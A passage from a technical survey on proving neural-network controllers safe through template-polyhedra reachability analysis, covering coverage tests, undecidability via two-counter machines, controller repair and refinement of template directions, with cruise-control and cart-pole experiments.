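The run ends at step 14, when a rectangle overlaps the bad states. The coverage test could not have passed before then, because each rectangle is larger than all the earlier ones. If the bad states began at $|x| = 1000$ instead, the overlap would occur at step 56, and an engineer who stopped the program at step 50 would record a timeout with the same cause.

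Octagons avoid the problem because they can represent the rotated square exactly. Its corners lie on the axes, 1.13 from the origin. The next step maps the square to $[-0.64, 0.64]^2$, which lies inside $X_0$, so the test passes at $k = 2$.

Bacci and colleagues report that rectangles and octagons failed on cruise control because of timeouts or "spurious counterexamples". If they proved an agent safe with their custom template, any overlap found with another template must be spurious. For agents without a proof, an overlap could be a real danger.

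### Sets that never repeat

A run can also continue forever without any imprecision. Let each step send $x$ to $0.5x + 1$, starting from $X_0 = [0,1]$, and let the bad states be those with $x \ge 3$. The exact reach sets are

$$X_1 = [1,\ 1.5], \qquad X_2 = [1.5,\ 1.75], \qquad X_3 = [1.75,\ 1.875],$$

and in general $X_t = [2 - 2^{1-t},\ 2 - 2^{-t}]$. Each interval begins where the previous one ends, so the coverage test fails every time. No state ever reaches 2. The interval $[0,2]$ is an inductive invariant that proves the system safe, since halving 2 and adding 1 gives 2 again. But after any number of steps, the union of the computed sets still stops short of 2, and the verifier finds this invariant only if something makes its sets larger than necessary.

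The reach sets can also keep moving. Let $x$ increase by 1 at each step, starting from $[0,1]$, and let the bad states be those with $x \le -1$. Then $X_t = [t, t+1]$, so each step adds new states. The set of all $x \ge 0$ is an invariant that avoids the bad states, but no bounded set is an invariant, so a template that bounds $x$ from above can't succeed. The same happens when octagons bound the positions of two cars on a road.

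More precision wouldn't help in either example, because the sets are already exact. Tighter sets may help with an overlap, but an endless run may need looser ones.

The early steps often don't reveal whether a run will end. Suppose the drifting system is a car that moves 1 m per step, either on a straight road or on a circular track 100 m long. Both runs produce the same sets for the first 98 steps. The test passes at step 100 on the track, when the car is back in $[0,1]$, but never passes on the road.

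For some safe systems, no finite union of polyhedra gives a proof. Fijalkow, Lefaucheux and colleagues (2019), in *On the Monniaux Problem in Abstract Interpretation*, give the example

$$(x, y) \;\mapsto\; \frac{1}{\sqrt 5}\,(x - 2y,\; 2x + y),$$

starting from the single point $(1, 0)$. Each step rotates the point by about 63.4 degrees without changing its distance from the origin. The angle is such that the point never returns to an earlier position, and over time it comes arbitrarily close to every point of the circle with radius 1. If the bad states are those with $|x| \ge 2$, the disc inside the circle is an invariant that proves safety. But the only finite union of polyhedra that is an invariant is the whole plane.

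No bounded union works. With the boundaries of its polyhedra included, such a union has a point farthest from the origin. The rotation preserves that point's distance from the origin, so the union must contain infinitely many points equally far away. But a polyhedron inside a disc can touch the edge of the disc only at its corners, and finitely many polyhedra have finitely many corners.

But if friction also reduced the distance from the origin by 0.1% at each step, a regular polygon with 71 sides would be an invariant.

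### Could a better verifier always finish?

The limit and drift examples have simple proofs that this procedure misses. But the theorem of Schilling and Zimmermann shows that no verifier can always find either a proof or a real danger for systems controlled by ReLU networks.

Their proof builds networks that simulate *two-counter machines*. A two-counter machine follows a numbered list of instructions that act on two counters, each holding a whole number from 0 upwards. An instruction can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from it (leaving 0 unchanged), or jump to a given line if the counter is 0. The machine stops when it reaches the last line. Two-counter machines can carry out any computation that a computer can, and a classical result shows that no algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it ever stops.

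The state of the control system consists of three numbers: the current line $p$ and the counters $c_0$ and $c_1$. The network first has to detect which line is current. For line $\ell$, three ReLU neurons are enough:

$$u = \max(p - \ell + 1,\ 0), \qquad v = \max(u - 1,\ 0), \qquad a = \max(u - 2v,\ 0).$$

If $p = \ell$, then $u = 1$, $v = 0$ and $a = 1$. For every other whole number $p$, the result is $a = 0$. With $a$ as a switch, further neurons can carry out the instruction on line $\ell$. One way to write them for counter $c_0$ is:

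| Instruction on line $\ell$ | New counter | New line |
|---|---|---|
| Add 1 | $c_0 + a$ | $p + a$ |
| Subtract 1 | $\max(c_0 - a,\ 0)$ | $p + a$ |
| Jump to line $m$ if $c_0 = 0$ | $c_0$ | $p + a + (m - \ell - 1)\max(a - c_0,\ 0)$ |

When $a = 0$, all three leave the state unchanged. The network computes every instruction in parallel. A program with $k$ lines has $k-1$ instructions, and on every line but the last, $k-2$ of the results are copies of the old state. The output layer adds the results and subtracts the old state $k-2$ times, which leaves the new state. On the last line every switch is 0, so the state doesn't change.

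The plant's next state is simply the network's output. The system starts at $(0,0,0)$, and the target set contains every state on the last line, so deciding whether the system reaches the target means deciding whether the machine stops.

For example, suppose line 0 of a program adds 1 to $c_0$, line 1 jumps to line 0 if $c_1 = 0$, and line 2 is the stop. The system goes through $(0,0,0)$, $(1,1,0)$, $(0,1,0)$, $(1,2,0)$ and so on, never reaching line 2. The exact sets never repeat, because $c_0$ keeps growing. A person can easily see that $c_1$ stays 0, but other programs are much harder to analyse. One searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes and stops if it finds one. Nobody knows whether such a number exists, and a verifier that always answered correctly could settle the question by checking the corresponding network.

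The networks in this construction have whole-number weights, three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers. Only their width grows with the program. Schilling and Zimmermann also give a version with one hidden layer, which places the six hidden layers and the output layer side by side and takes seven rounds of the control loop to do what the deeper network does in one. Seven extra numbers, one of them 1 and the rest 0, track the round, so that reaching the target counts only after a full calculation. This version needs more inputs and outputs as the program grows.

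The problem is decidable in principle on a real computer, because the computer stores only finitely many values and every state could be checked. But three 64-bit numbers have $2^{192}$ possible states, about $6 \times 10^{57}$, which is too many to check one by one in practice.

#### Confirming danger and confirming safety

A yes-or-no problem is *semi-decidable* if some algorithm eventually answers yes whenever the correct answer is yes, but may run forever when it is no. Reachability from a single initial state is semi-decidable when the arithmetic is exact, because a program can simulate the system and check each state against the target. With infinitely many initial states, the program needs to work with sets of states.

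Schilling and Zimmermann do this by writing real numbers as infinite strings of binary digits and using *Büchi automata*, finite machines that read infinite strings. Such an automaton can recognise which outputs of a ReLU network belong to which inputs. If another automaton does the same for the plant, a program can combine the two into one automaton for any number of rounds. The program can then check whether any initial state leads to the target in 0 rounds, 1 round, 2 rounds and so on. If the target is reachable, the program eventually detects this.

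This works for plants that switch between finitely many linear laws of motion, which can describe adaptive cruise control. The theorem assumes a deterministic plant, so it doesn't directly cover sensor errors or other disturbances.

An algorithm can detect every unsafe system in this class, but no algorithm can confirm safety for every safe one. If one could, running it alongside the search for danger would always give an answer, and this would decide reachability, which is impossible for this class.

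Faster computers and better templates can therefore reduce failures but not eliminate them. Any sound verifier for this class must fail to prove infinitely many safe systems safe, because if it missed only finitely many, a programmer could add a list of them and make it complete. If the verifier always stops, it must stop without an answer on some systems.

The networks that engineers train may not be among the theorem's hard cases. When the test fails for a particular cruise control agent, the more likely causes are an unsuitable template, a short time limit or a real fault in the controller.

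#### Searching for an invariant directly

The question of whether some invariant of a certain shape proves a system safe can be undecidable, just as safety itself can be. *The existence of polyhedral invariants is undecidable for linear systems* (Monniaux, 2026) considers programs that use only linear arithmetic, and invariants that assign each program location a convex polyhedron with any number of faces. It shows that no algorithm can decide for every such program whether suitable polyhedra exist, even if the program has only six numerical variables.

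His proof also uses counter machines, but adds a clock $t$ and a second number equal to $t(t+1)/2$, so that the points the run visits lie on a parabola. If the machine stops, there are finitely many points, and suitable polyhedra exist. If it runs forever, some polyhedron must contain infinitely many points of the parabola. Since that polyhedron has only finitely many faces, it must also contain points far below the curve, and the program's steps lead from these to the bad state.

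Fijalkow and colleagues proved a similar result about finite unions of polyhedra for programs that can choose freely between two linear maps at each step. But with a single linear map, one starting point and one point to avoid, an algorithm can decide whether a suitable union exists, provided that the union includes its boundary. A learned controller normally switches between many linear pieces depending on the state, so this algorithm doesn't apply to it.

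Monniaux points out that an algorithm can always find a polyhedral invariant if one exists, although no algorithm can always tell when there is none. The algorithm lists all candidate polyhedra and checks them one by one, which requires only linear arithmetic. It would eventually find $[0,2]$ in the limit example and $x \ge 0$ in the drift example. There are too many candidates for this to be practical, but it shows that the procedure fails on these two examples because of how it searches. For the rotation without shrinking, even an endless search through polyhedra would not find an invariant.

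When everything is linear, fixing the template in advance makes the question decidable for a single template polyhedron. Monniaux says the general algorithms for deciding it don't scale.

#### Does noise make the problem easier?

The network that simulates a counter machine depends on exact whole numbers. If $p$ is $\ell + 0.1$ instead of $\ell$, the switch $a$ is 0.9 instead of 1, and the counters stop being whole numbers. This suggests that systems whose behaviour survives small errors might be easier to analyse.

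*Measuring robustness of dynamical systems* (2023) defines a system as robust if every unreachable state stays unreachable when each step may contain a sufficiently small error. A set can then serve as proof that a state is unreachable if no step leaves the set, even with such errors. *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems* (2026) states that reachability is decidable for robust systems in discrete time. *Differential Equation Inductive Robustness Axiomatization* (2026) proves that in continuous time, either an algorithm decides the problem correctly or arbitrarily small perturbations can affect the problem.

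The rotation without shrinking isn't robust. An outward error of 0.001 per step takes the point from distance 1 to distance 3 in 2,000 steps, and the rotation soon carries it into the bad set. The limit and drift examples are robust, since small errors don't make the bad states reachable, yet the coverage test still never passes. By the theorems, some algorithm finishes on robust systems, but the procedure that waits for coverage doesn't always finish on them.

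### What to do with an inconclusive result

If the verifier has recorded which polyhedron each new one came from, it can trace an overlap with $B$ back to $X_0$. This gives the engineer an abstract path to investigate, which is a sequence of polyhedra and actions that ends in $B$.

#### Replaying the path

The verifier can check whether a real trajectory follows the path by solving one optimisation problem with a separate state variable for each step. Each state must be the exact successor of the previous one, the network must output the recorded action at each step, and the last state must be in $B$. A solution is a real counterexample. If there is no solution, no real trajectory follows this path, although one may still reach $B$ by another path.

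This takes a lot of computation for long paths, since each step needs its own copy of the network. A path of 467 steps, the average length of a successful cruise control run, would need almost 60,000 on-off variables for networks with 128 neurons. Replaying only the last few steps takes less computation and can be enough to expose a false alarm. In the rotation example, the overlap occurs at step 14. The rectangle at step 12 reaches $|x| = 4.40$, and two exact steps turn it into a square that reaches only 2.81. The overlap therefore can't be real, and the verifier doesn't need to go back to the start.

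#### Searching for a trajectory

Simulation can confirm a danger without solving a large optimisation problem. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) describes a method that searches for counterexamples using a neural network in place of the system. When the search finds a possible counterexample, a simulator runs it on the actual system model. If the trajectory misses the unsafe set, the method marks the counterexample as spurious, removes it from the initial set and searches again until it finds a real one or reaches its time or memory limit. The method can't prove the system safe, because removing single points from an infinite set can't show that no counterexample exists.

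*Out of the Shadows* (2025) deals with single networks, without a control loop. When the enclosure of a network's outputs overlaps the unsafe set, the method takes a point on the boundary of the overlap, works out a corresponding input and runs the real network on it. If the output is safe, the method refines and splits the input set and tries again.

#### Refining the sets

Splitting can remove false alarms in a control loop too. In the rotation example, cut the initial square into four quarters and enclose each one separately. The quarter $[0,1]^2$ then leads to

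$$[-0.57,\ 0.57] \times [0,\ 1.13] \quad\text{and then}\quad [-0.96,\ 0.32] \times [-0.32,\ 0.96].$$

The other quarters give the same rectangles turned by 90, 180 and 270 degrees. All four rectangles at step 2 lie inside $[-1,1]^2$, so the coverage test passes at $k = 2$ without octagons. The test must be against the union because each new rectangle extends across several quarters.

Adding directions to the template also refines the sets. Either change increases the number of optimisation problems, so an engineer who refines after every failure may get a timeout instead of a false alarm. Bacci and colleagues designed their templates by hand and mentioned automatic refinement as a possible extension.

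#### Repairing the controller

An engineer can also change the controller until the proof succeeds. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, a method that uses failed reachability runs to find the necessary changes. It works on controllers that divide the state space into finitely many boxes, called cells, and choose one fixed action in each.

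Changing only the last action before a crash often doesn't prevent it. In the earlier example with a closing speed of 8 m/s, ego has to start braking at least 32 m away. A controller that keeps its speed from there hits the lead car 4 seconds later, so the action that makes the crash unavoidable comes 40 steps before it.

When a reach set leads to an unsafe state, ReachECO searches backwards for a fix. It first looks for another action that is safe for one step. If there is none, it goes back a step and looks for actions that are safe for two steps, and so on. Different failures may require different actions in the same cell, so a solver looks for one action per cell that satisfies all the requirements, preferably staying close to the original controller. The verifier then recomputes the reach sets from the earliest step that the changes affect.

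To save work, the verifier merges boxes that lie in the same cell, but this can add unreachable states and cause a false alarm. If a merged box fails, the verifier repeats the previous step without merging. If the failure disappears, the verifier leaves the controller unchanged and stops merging at that point.

The method proves a repaired controller safe for unlimited time if all the boxes at one step lie inside the union of the boxes at the step before. This is stricter than coverage by all earlier sets, but all five cruise control agents that Kresse and colleagues repaired met the condition within 200 steps. In the chosen range, the initial set covered about 96% of the states from which braking could still prevent a crash. Verification and repair took 19 seconds on average when the method was given only the set of crash states and could use only full braking as a repair. They took 2 seconds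 when it was given the exact set of states from which a crash was unavoidable. The agents' average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861 after repair.

In another experiment, a controller steered a car past two obstacles. It had no collisions in 1,000 simulated runs, but the reach sets overlapped the unsafe set at step 3. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the new controller passed. The simulated runs had almost never visited some of these cells. Kresse and colleagues note that the original controller may have had a rare fault there, or the overlap may have been a false alarm. The repair did not show which explanation was correct.

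ReachECO always stops, given a finite limit on the number of steps, because there are only finitely many cells and actions to try. It can stop with a proof for unlimited time, a proof up to the limit, or the answer "unknown". The backward search takes a lot of computation when mistakes occur long before their consequences. For the largest cruise control initial set, the search had to look 11 or more steps ahead, which was infeasible with 11 possible actions per step unless the states from which failure was unavoidable were already known. The method also doesn't apply directly to the ReLU networks of the 2021 experiments, because their actions change along sloping boundaries that don't fit a fixed grid of boxes.

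## Which templates and time steps have let the test succeed?

If the coverage test fails, an engineer can change the template and try again without retraining the controller. In 2021 experiments on cruise control, Bacci and colleagues proved either none or most of the agents safe, depending on the template. They also tried two time-step lengths on the cart-pole, but the results were less clear.

### Three templates for one cruise control agent

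Bacci and colleagues ran the verifier with three templates on the agent that starts 20 to 40 m behind the lead car and learns to keep a distance of 10 m:

| Template | Overlap with the bad set | Coverage test |
|---|---|---|
| Rectangles | Yes, the distance reaches zero | No proof |
| Octagons | No | Never passes |
| Custom | No | Passes |

Rectangles can cause false alarms because they bound each position separately, as in the earlier example with the parallelogram. The risk is greater for an agent that follows closely, as this one learned to do. Suppose the lead car is between 100 and 110 m along the road. If the ego car is 10 to 12 m behind, the smallest rectangle includes both cars at 100 m, which causes a false alarm. If the ego car is 30 to 32 m behind, the smallest distance in the rectangle is 20 m, so there is no false alarm.

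Octagons avoid the false crash, but they move down the road with the cars. The coverage test would therefore fail with any controller, even if the verifier computed the reach sets exactly.

The custom template has eight directions, which bound four quantities from above and below. Bacci and colleagues explain the choice only briefly, but the equations of motion give a reason for each quantity:

| Quantity | Reason to keep it |
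|---|---|
| Distance, $x_{\text{lead}} - x_{\text{ego}}$ | It defines the bad set, and the controller reads it |
| Relative speed, $x'_{\text{lead}} - x'_{\text{ego}}$ | It determines the next distance |
| Ego's acceleration, $x''_{\text{ego}}$ | It determines the next relative speed |
| The lead car's speed, $x'_{\text{lead}}$ | With the relative speed, it gives ego's speed, which the controller reads |

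Write $d$ for the distance, $w$ for the relative speed and $a$ for ego's acceleration. One step is then

$$d^+ = d + 0.1\,w, \qquad w^+ = w - 0.1\,a, \qquad a^+ = \pm 1,$$

where the controller chooses the sign of $a^+$ after reading $d$ and ego's speed, $28 - w$. Absolute position doesn't appear anywhere, so the verifier loses nothing by ignoring it.

The custom template is an ordinary rectangle when the model uses distance and relative speed as its coordinates. Rectangles failed in the original model because it describes the cars by their separate positions. An engineer who had started with distance and relative speed could have used rectangles.

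### What does it cost to drop a variable?

Removing a direction from the template can only enlarge the enclosure of a given set, so the enclosure still contains every real successor. Dropping a variable is therefore always sound, but the verifier must then assume that the variable could have any value when it computes the next set.

Leaving a variable out of the template can ruin the proof if the variable matters. If the cruise control template left out ego's acceleration, $X_1$ would include every conceivable acceleration, $X_2$ every relative speed and $X_3$ every distance, including zero, so the run would end in a false alarm at step 3. If the template left out the lead car's speed, the verifier could no longer bound ego's speed and would have to consider every speed the network could take as input. At a short distance, some of those speeds might make the network accelerate when the real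 car would brake.

The cart-pole template is an octagon over the pole's angle $\theta$ and angular velocity $\theta'$. The cart's position can also matter to safety because the network takes it as an input, though Bacci writes in the thesis that the position doesn't contribute to proving or disproving safety.

For example, suppose a controller balances the pole well within 5 m of the centre, but further out it always pushes the cart back towards the centre and lets the pole fall. If the cart never moves more than 1 m from the centre, the system is safe. However, the template still includes states where the cart is 10 m away, so the verifier raises a false alarm. Bounding the position would exclude those states, but the coverage test might then never pass if the cart drifted slowly in one direction.

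A successful proof with this template covers every cart position and speed, provided that the constant $M$ in the network's encoding is large enough. This is more than the task requires, since a real cart starts near the centre. For some of the cart-pole agents without a proof, the attempt may have failed only because of this extra requirement.

### The 2021 experiments

Bacci and colleagues tested their method on three plants. They trained the agents with proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update changes the controller. Every network had two hidden layers, each with 32 neurons for the bouncing ball and 64 for the other two plants. They limited each verification run to 300 seconds on a four-core computer with 64 GB of memory.

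#### Bouncing ball

The state consists of the ball's height and velocity. The ball loses 10% of its speed at each bounce, and each hit by the controller adds 4 m/s to its downward speed. The reward encouraged the agent to keep the ball moving while hitting it as little as possible. Verification starts with the ball at a height of 7 to 10 m and a velocity of 0 to 0.1 m/s.

According to Bacci's thesis, the bad set is the single state in which the ball is on the ground with zero velocity. The invariant is a finite union of polyhedra that include their boundaries, so if it excludes a point, it also excludes a small region around that point. A proof therefore also rules out a ball that comes arbitrarily close to rest on the ground, although the paper doesn't report the size of the margin.

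The printed bounce rule can't be quite right. It applies whenever the height is zero or less and sets the next height to zero, so it would apply again at the following step, and the ball would never leave the ground after its first impact. The prototype presumably applies the rule only when the ball is moving downwards.

#### Cruise control

Bacci and colleagues trained 22 agents with different random seeds and the two reward functions described earlier. With the reward that only counts steps without a crash, they required an average score of 1,000, the maximum, before attempting verification. With the reward that also penalises deviations from a target distance, they required at least −20, a threshold they chose by experiment. The proof rates therefore describe agents that had already done well in simulation, and an untested agent might be much less likely to pass.

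They verified the agents with and without sensor errors. The thesis repeats the starting ranges that make a crash unavoidable under the printed equations, so it doesn't resolve that inconsistency.

#### Cart-pole

The pole must stay within 12 degrees of upright. The cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular velocity all start between −0.05 and 0.05. Bacci and colleagues removed the benchmark's limits on the cart's position, so a controller can count as safe even if it keeps the pole upright by driving the cart further and further away. An engineer with a finite track would have to prove separately that the cart stays on it.

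They trained two agents for each of three reward functions, one at a time step of 0.02 seconds and the other at 0.001 seconds. They then verified all six at both time steps.

#### Results

| Plant | Template | Proved safe | Average $k$ | Average polyhedra | Average runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | Rectangles | 11 of 11 | 237 | 477 | 40 s |
| Bouncing ball | Octagons | 11 of 11 | 203 | 411 | 47 s |
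| Cruise control, exact readings | Custom | 20 of 22 | 467 | 610 | 171 s |
| Cruise control, errors up to 0.05 | Custom | 5 of 22 | 226 | 337 | 124 s |
| Cart-pole, time step 0.001 s | Custom | 4 of 6 | 27 | 18 | 67 s |
| Cart-pole, time step 0.02 s | Custom | 3 of 6 | 100 | 125 | 174 s |

The numbers of polyhedra are those after pruning, and all the averages cover only successful runs.

For cruise control with exact readings, the test passed after an average of 46.7 seconds of simulated driving, less than half of a 100-second training episode. A conventional check up to the same step would compute almost all of these reach sets but prove safety only for those 46.7 seconds.

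The bouncing ball didn't need a custom template because its height and velocity keep returning to the same ranges, whereas the cars' positions drift away. The test succeeded in fewer steps and with fewer polyhedra using octagons than using rectangles, but octagons took slightly longer because each enclosure needs eight maximisations instead of four.

The test failed for every cruise control and cart-pole agent when the templates were rectangles or octagons. Bacci and colleagues instead used one custom template for all 22 cruise control agents and another for all six cart-pole agents. Designing a template by hand is less of a burden if it works for every controller of the same plant, since an engineer may retrain the network many times. It is still a burden when the plant's equations are harder to understand than those for cruise control.

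### How should the results be read?

When the readings contain errors, Bacci and colleagues prove 5 of the 22 cruise control agents safe. They report no crash for the other 17, so anywhere from 5 to 22 agents could be safe, although they write that only a small fraction "remain safe".

Sensor errors can make a proof harder even if the agent handles them well. Near the boundary between braking and accelerating, an error of 0.05 can change the network's choice. The verifier then has to follow both actions from the same states, which produces more polyhedra and leaves less time to reach coverage. The errors may also cause real crashes, but showing this would require finding a trajectory that ends in one. A simulator could search for one by choosing the least favourable error at each step.

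The averages are also easy to misread, because they include only successful runs. These took 124 seconds on average with sensor errors and 171 seconds without them. Errors could have slowed verification and still lowered the average, by pushing slow runs past the time limit. Suppose that four agents need 100, 200, 290 and 400 seconds without errors, and that the limit is 300 seconds. Three succeed, in an average of 197 seconds. If errors doubled each agent's time, only the first would succeed, and the average would be almost unchanged at 200 seconds. If errors tripled the times of the three slower agents and didn't affect the fastest, the average would fall to 100 seconds.

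The same problem affects the average $k$ and the number of polyhedra. Results for the five agents that succeeded in both settings would make a better comparison, but the paper doesn't give them separately.

Bacci and colleagues found no strong correlation between the reward function and safety, and left the reward functions out of their table. Only two of the 22 agents with exact readings failed, and the cart-pole had only two agents per reward function, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

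### The range-analysis baseline

Bacci and colleagues compared their method with only one other way to seek a proof for unlimited time, the analysis with separate ranges described earlier. They built this baseline themselves and call it naive. Every run of the baseline either ended in an overlap with the bad set or reached the time limit. It failed even on the 11 bouncing ball agents, all of which the main method could prove safe with plain rectangles.

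In cruise control, separate ranges can permit acceleration at every combination of distance and speed. The verifier then has to include a run in which the ego car accelerates until it hits the lead car, and no template can remove that run.

The baseline's failure is good evidence for keeping the network and the plant in the same optimisation problem. It is weaker evidence of how the method compares with other verifiers. Bacci and colleagues didn't test the method against existing tools for neural networks, because those tools could only check a bounded number of steps.

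### Does a shorter time step help?

For the cart-pole, the verifier proved four of six agents safe with the shorter time step and three of six with the longer one. Successful runs with the shorter step ended after 27 steps instead of 100 and took 67 seconds instead of 174. Bacci and colleagues conclude that shorter time steps reduce verification time and make the verifier more likely to find an invariant early.

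The evidence for this is weak. The number of proofs differs by only one agent, the averages come from four runs in one case and three in the other, and the paper doesn't report how many agents succeeded at both time steps.

There is a plausible reason for the effect, though. With a shorter step, a controller can correct its last action sooner and so overshoots less. Let a controller push a number $x$ towards zero at a speed of 1, so that each step subtracts $\tau$ if $x \ge 0$ and adds $\tau$ otherwise. Start with $X_0 = [-0.05, 0.05]$. If $\tau = 0.02$, then $X_1 = [-0.03, 0.03]$, counting both actions at zero, and the coverage test passes at once. If $\tau = 0.2$, the first step overshoots:

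$$X_1 = [-0.2,\ -0.15] \cup [0.15,\ 0.2].$$

The next step returns to $X_0$, so the test passes at $k = 2$. But if the bad states are those with $|x| \ge 0.18$, the system with the longer step is unsafe and the one with the shorter step is safe.

Shorter steps also reduce an error specific to the cart-pole encoding. The verifier uses a table to bound the pole's angular acceleration, then multiplies the acceleration by $\tau$ to update the angular velocity. If the table's upper bound is too high by 0.5 rad/s², the angular velocity after one step can be too high by 0.01 rad/s when $\tau = 0.02$, but only by 0.0005 rad/s when $\tau = 0.001$. The additional steps would cancel this advantage over the same simulated time, but successful runs with the shorter step needed only 0.027 seconds on average, compared with 2 seconds for the longer step, so errors had little time to build up.

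This suggests that shorter steps help most when the system starts close to where the controller will keep it, as the upright pole does. In cruise control, the cars may start 40 m apart and settle at 10 m, and closing that gap takes the same driving time whatever the time step. If coverage still took 46.7 seconds of driving at a time step of 0.01 seconds, the verifier would have to compute 4,670 sets instead of 467.

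The time step in these experiments is also part of the system. At 0.001 seconds, the controller makes 1,000 decisions per second, and at 0.02 seconds it makes 50. A proof for the faster controller doesn't apply to the slower one, so an engineer can shorten the step to get a proof only if the real controller can run at that speed.

### Finding directions from false alarms

Bacci and colleagues chose their directions by hand. Giacobbe had already worked on finding directions automatically for systems without neural networks, by identifying which direction would have prevented a false alarm.

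Let $d$ be the distance to the lead car in metres and $v$ the closing speed in m/s, with steps of one second. Suppose that at some step $v$ is between 0 and 10 and $d = v + 10$, so a car that is closing in faster is also further away. After one second, the distance is always $d - v = 10$ m. The smallest rectangle containing these states is $10 \le d \le 20$, $0 \le v \le 10$. It also includes the state $d = 10$, $v = 10$, which leads to a crash because the distance falls to zero after one second.

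This false alarm disappears if the template bounds $d - v$, because $d - v$ is always 10 in the real set. The choice of $d - v$ comes from substituting the law of motion into the condition for a crash: the next distance is zero or less exactly when $d - v \le 0$.

If the false alarm occurs a step later, the same substitution works twice. Suppose ego brakes and $v$ falls by 1 m/s in each step. The distance after two steps is then

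$$(d - v) - (v - 1) = d - 2v + 1,$$

and the template needs the direction $d - 2v$. In general, if a step sends $x$ to $Ax + b$, then

$$\langle \delta, Ax + b\rangle = \langle A^{\mathsf T}\delta,\ x\rangle + \langle \delta, b\rangle.$$

To bound the next set exactly in the direction $\delta$, the verifier needs a bound on the current set in the direction $A^{\mathsf T}\delta$.

*Counterexample-guided Refinement of Template Polyhedra* (Bogomolov, Frehse and colleagues, 2017) automated the choice of template directions for *hybrid automata*, systems that switch between a finite number of modes, such as cruising and slowing down. In the systems it covers, each mode restricts how fast the variables can change. When a run ends in a false alarm, the program looks for a chain of half-spaces along the path. Each half-space must contain everything that can follow from the previous one, and the last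 must rule out the bad mode. The program adds the directions of these half-spaces to the template and starts again.

For systems with convex constraints, they proved that such a chain exists for every false path, apart from some exceptional cases, and that convex optimisation can find it. The new directions also remove every other false path through the same sequence of modes, however long the system stays in each mode. Otherwise, a proof over unlimited time might require the program to remove an endless series of false paths that differ only in their timing.

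One of their benchmarks was a platoon of cars with adaptive cruise control. The program started with an empty template, and they compared it with a version that started with octagons:

| Cars | Directions found from an empty template | Total time | Directions in the octagons | Total time with octagons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 0.4 s | 512 | 0.9 s |
| 5 | 64 | 1.1 s | 1,600 | Over 24 hours |
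| 6 | 160 | 43 s | 4,608 | Over 24 hours |
| 7 | 384 | 573 s | 12,544 | Over 24 hours |

The direction counts are totals over all modes. With seven cars there are 128 modes, so the program found an average of three directions per mode, compared with 98 in the octagons. The octagon runs that timed out never produced a false alarm. Bogomolov and colleagues explain that the extra directions made the regions larger and larger, and conclude that small templates help the analysis converge. Most of the 573 seconds went into earlier attempts that ended in false alarms, and the final proof took about 4 seconds.

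#### A spiral that octagons never close

The following year, *Space-time Interpolants* by Frehse, Giacobbe and Henzinger extended the approach to systems whose variables follow linear differential equations. In its introductory example, a point spirals outwards around a small box, and the task is to prove that the point never hits the box. The verifier encloses the motion over short intervals of time, and shorter intervals give tighter enclosures.

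With octagons, the verifier avoided the box only when the intervals were shortened to 1/64 of a time unit, and it still never found an invariant. When it also took directions from false alarms, intervals of 1/16 were enough, and it found an invariant at time 6.25, after almost one full turn. A version that set the length of each interval separately needed only five directions and intervals averaging about 1/8.

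The octagons would have failed even with more precision. Each turn multiplies the point's distance from the centre by about 1.87, so an invariant, which must contain whole trajectories, has to extend infinitely far in some direction. As in cruise control, the proof depended on leaving out a bound that the safety claim didn't need.

#### Would this work for a neural network?

Refinement by adding directions relies on the sets along a path being convex, and a network can make them nonconvex. In an earlier example, the successors filled the intervals $[1.4, 1.6]$ and $[2.2, 2.4]$. If the bad state is 1.9, any half-space that contains both intervals also contains 1.9, so no additional direction can remove the false alarm. The verifier has to split the set instead.

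Frehse and colleagues face a similar difficulty because the states that a system passes through over an interval of time don't generally form a convex set. Their program divides the interval until every part has a suitable chain of half-spaces. With a ReLU network, a verifier could instead fix which neurons are on and off at each step. If the plant is also linear, each set of states along the path is then convex, but there may be far too many combinations to handle separately. A practical method would probably need both a few divisions and a few new directions.

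### Finding directions from the network

Entesari and Fazlyab start from the network's weights instead of a false alarm. Their method follows the faces of a polyhedron forwards through each layer. For a linear layer $y = Wx + b$ with an invertible matrix $W$, a face $\langle c, x\rangle \le r$ becomes

$$\langle c,\ W^{-1}(y-b)\rangle \le r,$$

so its new direction is $(W^{-1})^{\mathsf T}c$. For example, if a layer sends $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(x_1 + x_2,\ x_2)$, the face $x_1 \le 1$ becomes $y_1 - y_2 \le 1$. For other matrices, the method uses a generalised inverse, which may give only approximate directions. After each ReLU layer, it adds faces for the condition that no output is negative. It then combines the directions from the network with those from the plant and removes near-duplicates.

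The resulting shapes can be very accurate but require more computation. For a quadrotor with six state variables, Entesari and Fazlyab solved 426 optimisation problems over 12 time steps, which took 214 seconds. Everett and colleagues' earlier method, with 12 directions per step, took 19 seconds but gave looser sets.

The paper doesn't try to prove safety for unlimited time, and its templates would make the coverage test harder in two ways. First, the directions change from step to step, so the verifier can't compare two polyhedra by comparing lists of bounds. Second, the paper proves that its method turns a bounded polyhedron into another bounded one when the weight matrices have full rank. Bounded sets are useful over 12 steps, but for two cars described by their positions on a road, these sets keep moving and the coverage test never passes.

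Bacci's thesis also adapts a template to a network in another way. In the chapter on controllers that choose actions at random, the slope of one template follows the network's *decision boundary*, where its preferred action changes. This is meant to reduce the number of abstract states. Many small rectangles are needed to follow a diagonal boundary, but a face parallel to the boundary can separate the two sides with one cut.

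Some recent tools still use simple shapes. CLIPPER works with boxes by default, and so do Li and colleagues in their tutorial, which presents the resulting reach sets as a basis for proofs over a finite number of steps. Manganaris and colleagues report in their 2026 survey that a substantial part of recent work on verifying learned controllers uses reachability analysis, and that early methods often had large over-approximation errors.

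It is unclear whether anyone has combined automatic template refinement with a coverage test for a neural controller. Until such a method is available, choosing better coordinates, as in the cruise control example, may be the simplest substitute.

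## What else helps the procedure terminate?

Even with a good template, the coverage test may never pass. In an earlier example, each step sends $x$ to $0.5x + 1$, starting from $X_0 = [0,1]$. The exact reach sets approach 2 but never reach it, so every new set contains numbers that no earlier set contains. Suppose a state is bad if $x \ge 2.1$, only 0.1 above the limit.

Adding states to $X_{t+1}$ before computing $X_{t+2}$ can help the procedure terminate, and a passed coverage test is still a proof. However, the added states or their successors may overlap the bad set.

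### Starting from a larger set

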